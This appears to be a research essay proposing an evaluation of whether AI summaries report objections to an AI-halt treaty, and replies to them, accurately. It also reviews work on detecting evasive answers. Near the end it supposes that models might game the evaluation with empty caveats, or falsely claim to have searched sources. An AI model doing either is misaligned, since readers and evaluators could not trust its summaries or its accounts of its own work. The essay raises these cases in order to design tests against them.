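> Advocates want an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, which they believe could kill everyone. Critics object that a halt would fail if even one project carried on. Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, argues that a single country outside the treaty could attract the world's AI investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that a coalition of major powers could deter such a country, by force if necessary. Leicht doubts that the United States has the influence to build an international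 institution quickly, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that world leaders may not come to believe in the danger. To find secret projects, MIRI's researchers would track AI chips, but they concede that the treaty might not survive the discovery of a method that needs few chips. These are doubts about whether a halt would work, not about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Leicht would start with transparency rules and audits, but he doesn't say what should happen if an audit finds a system too dangerous to build. (Sources: MIRI's treaty paper, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Leicht's essay and his response to a critic, as of December 2026.)

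The summary that omits the objection contains only accurate sentences, so checking each one against the sources would reveal no errors. It looks balanced because it mentions a criticism, but that criticism is about the downsides of a successful halt. A reader would probably conclude that people disagree about whether a halt is worth those downsides, and that enforcing one is a routine job for inspectors.

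The summary that treats the objection as decisive contains the false claim that advocates have published no answers. It presents a doubt as a certainty and dismisses the risk because of doubts about the remedy. It also omits the question of whether any other policy would stop a secret project.

The summary that follows the procedure leaves open whether a halt would work, but it separates the open refusal from the secret project, so the reader can see that Leicht's doubt applies to only one of them. It also reports the advocates' concessions as they made them. MIRI's researchers conceded that a new method might get around the treaty, which is a much smaller concession than saying that inspectors couldn't find anything.

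This summary is several times as long as the others, and many users will want something shorter. The essentials fit into about 40 words:

> Critics say that a secret project or a country outside the treaty could defeat a halt. Advocates propose chip tracking and threats of force. Critics doubt that a coalition would form quickly, and advocates concede that some projects might need few chips.

This version omits the names, the sources and the test of Leicht's alternative. An AI system could provide those if the user asks for more, but it shouldn't omit that advocates have replied and that critics dispute part of the reply.

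### An evaluation that researchers could run

To find out how often AI systems write summaries like the third one, researchers could collect 50 policy debates, each with a packet of speeches, reports and articles. About half should be unrelated to AI, so that developers can't score well just by teaching their models about one controversy.

Two experts would read each packet separately, without seeing any summaries. They would list the objections, mark the important ones, give each a status and note the passage that contains the reply. A third expert would settle disagreements. Each model would then summarize every packet twice, in 250 words or fewer each time, once after a plain request and once with the five steps in its instructions. Comparing the two summaries would show whether a model can't report objections correctly or does so only when asked.

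Scorers who didn't know which model wrote a summary would calculate two main figures. Objection recall is the share of important objections that the summary includes. Status accuracy is the share of included objections whose status the summary reports correctly.

Cunningham and colleagues have proposed similar measures for parliamentary debates. Their recall is the share of a debate's arguments that appear in the summary, and their precision is the share of the summary's arguments that come from the debate. They haven't calculated either yet, because software would first have to match arguments between the two texts. They consider precision more important, since a summary has to leave some arguments out but shouldn't invent any. Recall is more useful if it counts only important objections. Their longest debate contained 198 arguments, so a summary with 20 of them would have a recall of about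 10% even if it included every argument that mattered.

Suppose a debate has eight important objections. Advocates have given undisputed answers to two and disputed answers to three. They have conceded one, deferred one, and not addressed one. The table scores three summaries of this debate.

| Summary | Objections included | Correct statuses | Objection recall | Status accuracy | Share of all eight with correct status |
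|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad but careless | 6 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| Short but careful | 4 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Calls everything disputed | 8 | 3 | 100% | 38% | 38% |

A model could get perfect status accuracy by mentioning only the easiest objection, or perfect recall by listing all eight and calling each one disputed, so researchers should publish both figures along with the last column. They should also count invented replies separately, because a summary could get the status right even if it replaces a real answer about chip tracking with an imaginary one about satellites.

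A test of 50 debates with eight important objections each would contain 400 objections. If a model included 75% of them, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, or perhaps 5 or 6 because a model that misses one objection in a debate is likely to miss others. That is precise enough to separate good models from poor ones, but not to rank models with similar scores.

### Paired tests

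A model can get an objection's status right by luck. To check for this, researchers could give it two versions of the same packet, one with the reply to an objection and one without. The status it reports for that objection should change from "answered" to "not addressed in the sources searched" when the reply is removed, and the other statuses should stay the same. Researchers should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right, because a model that calls every objection answered would be right on half of the packets but would never get a whole pair right.

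A harder version of the test would replace the reply with a fluent paragraph about how dangerous superintelligence is. The model should then give the objection the same status as if the reply were missing. If it reports that the objection was answered, it has mistaken an evasion for an answer.

Well-known debates work poorly for these tests because a model may have learned MIRI's reply in training and may report it even when researchers have removed it from the packet. That would help a user but spoil the experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented policies.

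Researchers could also test for political slant by giving a model the same bill, objection and reply twice, once with a Democratic sponsor and once with a Republican one. Suppose that, out of 200 such pairs, the model left out only the Republican's reply in 30 and only the Democrat's in 14. If the model treated both parties alike, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The same method could test for a slant toward AI companies, by attributing one proposal to a company in half of the packets and to a campaign group in the rest.

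### What readers believe afterwards

A summary can score well and still mislead people, for instance if they skip the sentence on the objection's status, so researchers should also test summaries on readers. They could randomly assign people to read one of the three summaries of the AI halt or the full packet, then ask whether advocates had replied to the objection, whether critics disputed the reply, how likely a halt was to work, and how dangerous superintelligence would be.

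Readers of the full packet provide the standard for comparison. If 70% of them know that advocates have replied, a summary does well when 65% of its own readers know this and fails when only 20% do. The question about danger would show whether readers had taken doubts about the halt's feasibility as a reason to doubt the risk.

Testing readers is expensive, so researchers would want software to do some of the scoring. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives some reason to think this could work for comparing summarizing models, though less for judging single summaries. The small model its researchers trained to score summaries matched individual human ratings only moderately. Its ranking of five summarizing models by overall score had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking, but with only five models, a correlation that high would turn up by chance about 12% of the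 time.

### Teaching software to recognize evasive answers

Expert labels would be the most expensive part of the evaluation. Research on evasive politicians gives an idea of how much of the labeling a program could do.

Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *I Never Said That*, collected 287 interviews with four American presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers used ChatGPT to split the questions and had people check the results, producing 3,445 question-answer pairs. Three trained annotators, supervised by an expert, labeled each answer as a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent, meaning that listeners could interpret it in more than one way. They also chose among nine narrower labels.

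In their example, someone asks, "Have you seen my chocolates?" "I don't know" is a clear non-reply. "The children were in your room this morning" is ambivalent, because it implies an answer without stating one. "You should not keep your chocolates all around the house" is also ambivalent, but it is a deflection that gives none of the information requested.

The annotators found some of these distinctions difficult. On 317 pairs that all three labeled, their agreement was 0.64 for the three broad labels and 0.48 for the nine narrow ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rarely confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply, and disagreed mostly about whether an answer was ambivalent.

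In 2026, teams competed to automate this labeling in a contest called CLARITY. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report the results on 237 new pairs in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*. The contest used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts rare and common labels equally. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of the training answers were ambivalent. A program that called every answer ambivalent would be right 59% of the time on that data but would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.25.

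The best system scored 0.89 on the three broad labels and 0.68 on the nine narrow ones, where the next team scored 0.61 and the median was about 0.52. The top five systems on the broad labels all relied mainly on prompting large language models. Even the simplest methods had some success. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) got its best result, 0.80 on the broad labels, with a prompt containing 27 examples.

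The 0.89 score is somewhat generous because two people labeled each of the new pairs and the organizers counted either label as correct. When the two disagreed, a system that picked one of the three broad labels at random would have been right two-thirds of the time. The Duluth team's system mostly confused ambivalent answers with clear replies, as the human annotators had.

The winning team's system first classified each answer as one of the nine kinds, then used that to work out the broad label. Thomas and colleagues conclude that this order is more reliable than starting with the broad label. Software that labels replies to feasibility objections could likewise record what a reply does, such as describing a way to find hidden chips, promising a later review or returning to the danger, before choosing a status.

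### What software could label, and what it couldn't

The CLARITY labels don't match answer statuses exactly. If someone asks whether inspectors could find a small training site and an advocate says "No", that is a clear reply in an interview, but in a policy debate it is also a concession. Baroness Lloyd's refusal to speculate about future legislation would be labeled a clear non-reply, but its answer status is "deferred". No CLARITY label records whether a critic later disputed the answer.

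The contest was also easier because each answer came straight after its question. An advocate's reply to an objection may be in another document, or in a definition like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, so software has to find the reply before it can classify it as evasive or not.

A sensible approach would be to have software split up objections, search for possible replies and flag likely dodges, while experts decide which objections are important and check the uncertain cases. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies, of which 300 are dodges. If software flags 80% of the dodges and wrongly flags 10% of the real answers, it will flag 240 dodges and 70 answers. Experts who read only those 310 replies would correct the 70 mistakes but miss the other 60 dodges. If they also read a random 100 of the 690 unflagged replies, for a total of 410 instead of 1,000, they would find about nine more dodges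 and could estimate how many remained.

Experts should always check a label about a real person before anyone publishes it. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating their systems' output as stand-alone evidence about politicians, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as evasive. Their data also came only from American presidents speaking English, which is very different from a technical paper on verifying treaties.

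### When experts disagree about status

If an advocate replies that a coalition would threaten a holdout with force, one expert might call the objection answered, while another might say the reply doesn't address the obstacle because it assumes a coalition already exists. Cunningham and colleagues' experts, who only had to decide whether one argument attacked or supported another, agreed about 77% of the time.

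Some of this disagreement would disappear if experts labeled what the documents contain without judging whether the reply is convincing. They would ask whether the reply, if true, would reduce the obstacle, and whether a critic in the packet disputes the reply. Researchers should also recruit experts who support the policy and experts who oppose it. If the two groups label the same packet differently, their views on the policy are probably affecting their labels.

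When experts still disagree about an objection's status, the scoring should reflect how they split. If two of three experts choose "answered" and one chooses "conceded", a summary could get two-thirds of a point for "answered" and one-third for "conceded". CLARITY's rule would give a full point for either. Researchers should also report how often the experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on 77% of statuses, a model that matches an expert on 75% does about as well as another expert.

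### Replies outside the packet

A packet of documents never contains everything that advocates have written. This doesn't matter in the main evaluation, because the correct status is "not addressed in the sources searched" and everyone has the same sources. But people who ask an AI system about a treaty want to know whether any reply exists, so a second version of the evaluation should let models search the web.

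The experts would then have to search too, and they might miss some replies. Researchers can estimate how many by having two experts search independently. Suppose one expert finds 40 replies, the other finds 35, and 28 replies are on both lists. The second expert found 28 of the first one's 40, or 70%. If she also found 70% of all the replies, there are about 50. Together the two found 47, so about three are still missing. The true number is probably higher, since both experts will tend to find the replies that are easiest to find.

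A model may also find a reply that both experts missed. Scorers should check the passage the model cites and, if the reply is real, correct the label rather than mark the model wrong for being more thorough than the experts. They then have to recalculate every model's score, including those of models that agreed with the mistaken label.

### Empty caveats

If developers train models to score well on this evaluation, the models may learn to add a sentence like "However, significant enforcement challenges remain" to every summary. That sentence sounds fair, but readers can't learn from it what the challenges are or whether anyone has answered them.

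Scorers could guard against this by counting an objection only if the summary names the specific obstacle. To check, they could show people the caveat by itself and ask which of ten debates it came from. "Enforcement challenges remain" would fit all ten, so people would guess right about 10% of the time. They would match "A country could split its training among small sites" to the AI treaty debate almost every time.

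Some of the debates should also contain objections that advocates have fully answered, because a model that habitually writes "this remains disputed" would get those wrong. Macro-F1 would penalize this habit more than accuracy does. In the example with eight objections, the summary that called everything disputed had a status accuracy of 38%, but its macro-F1 across the five statuses would be 0.11.

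A model that hadn't searched could still write "no reply appears in the sources searched", which would be a convincing but empty caveat. Readers can't detect this from the summary, but researchers who let models use the web can compare the sources the summary lists with a log of the pages the model opened.
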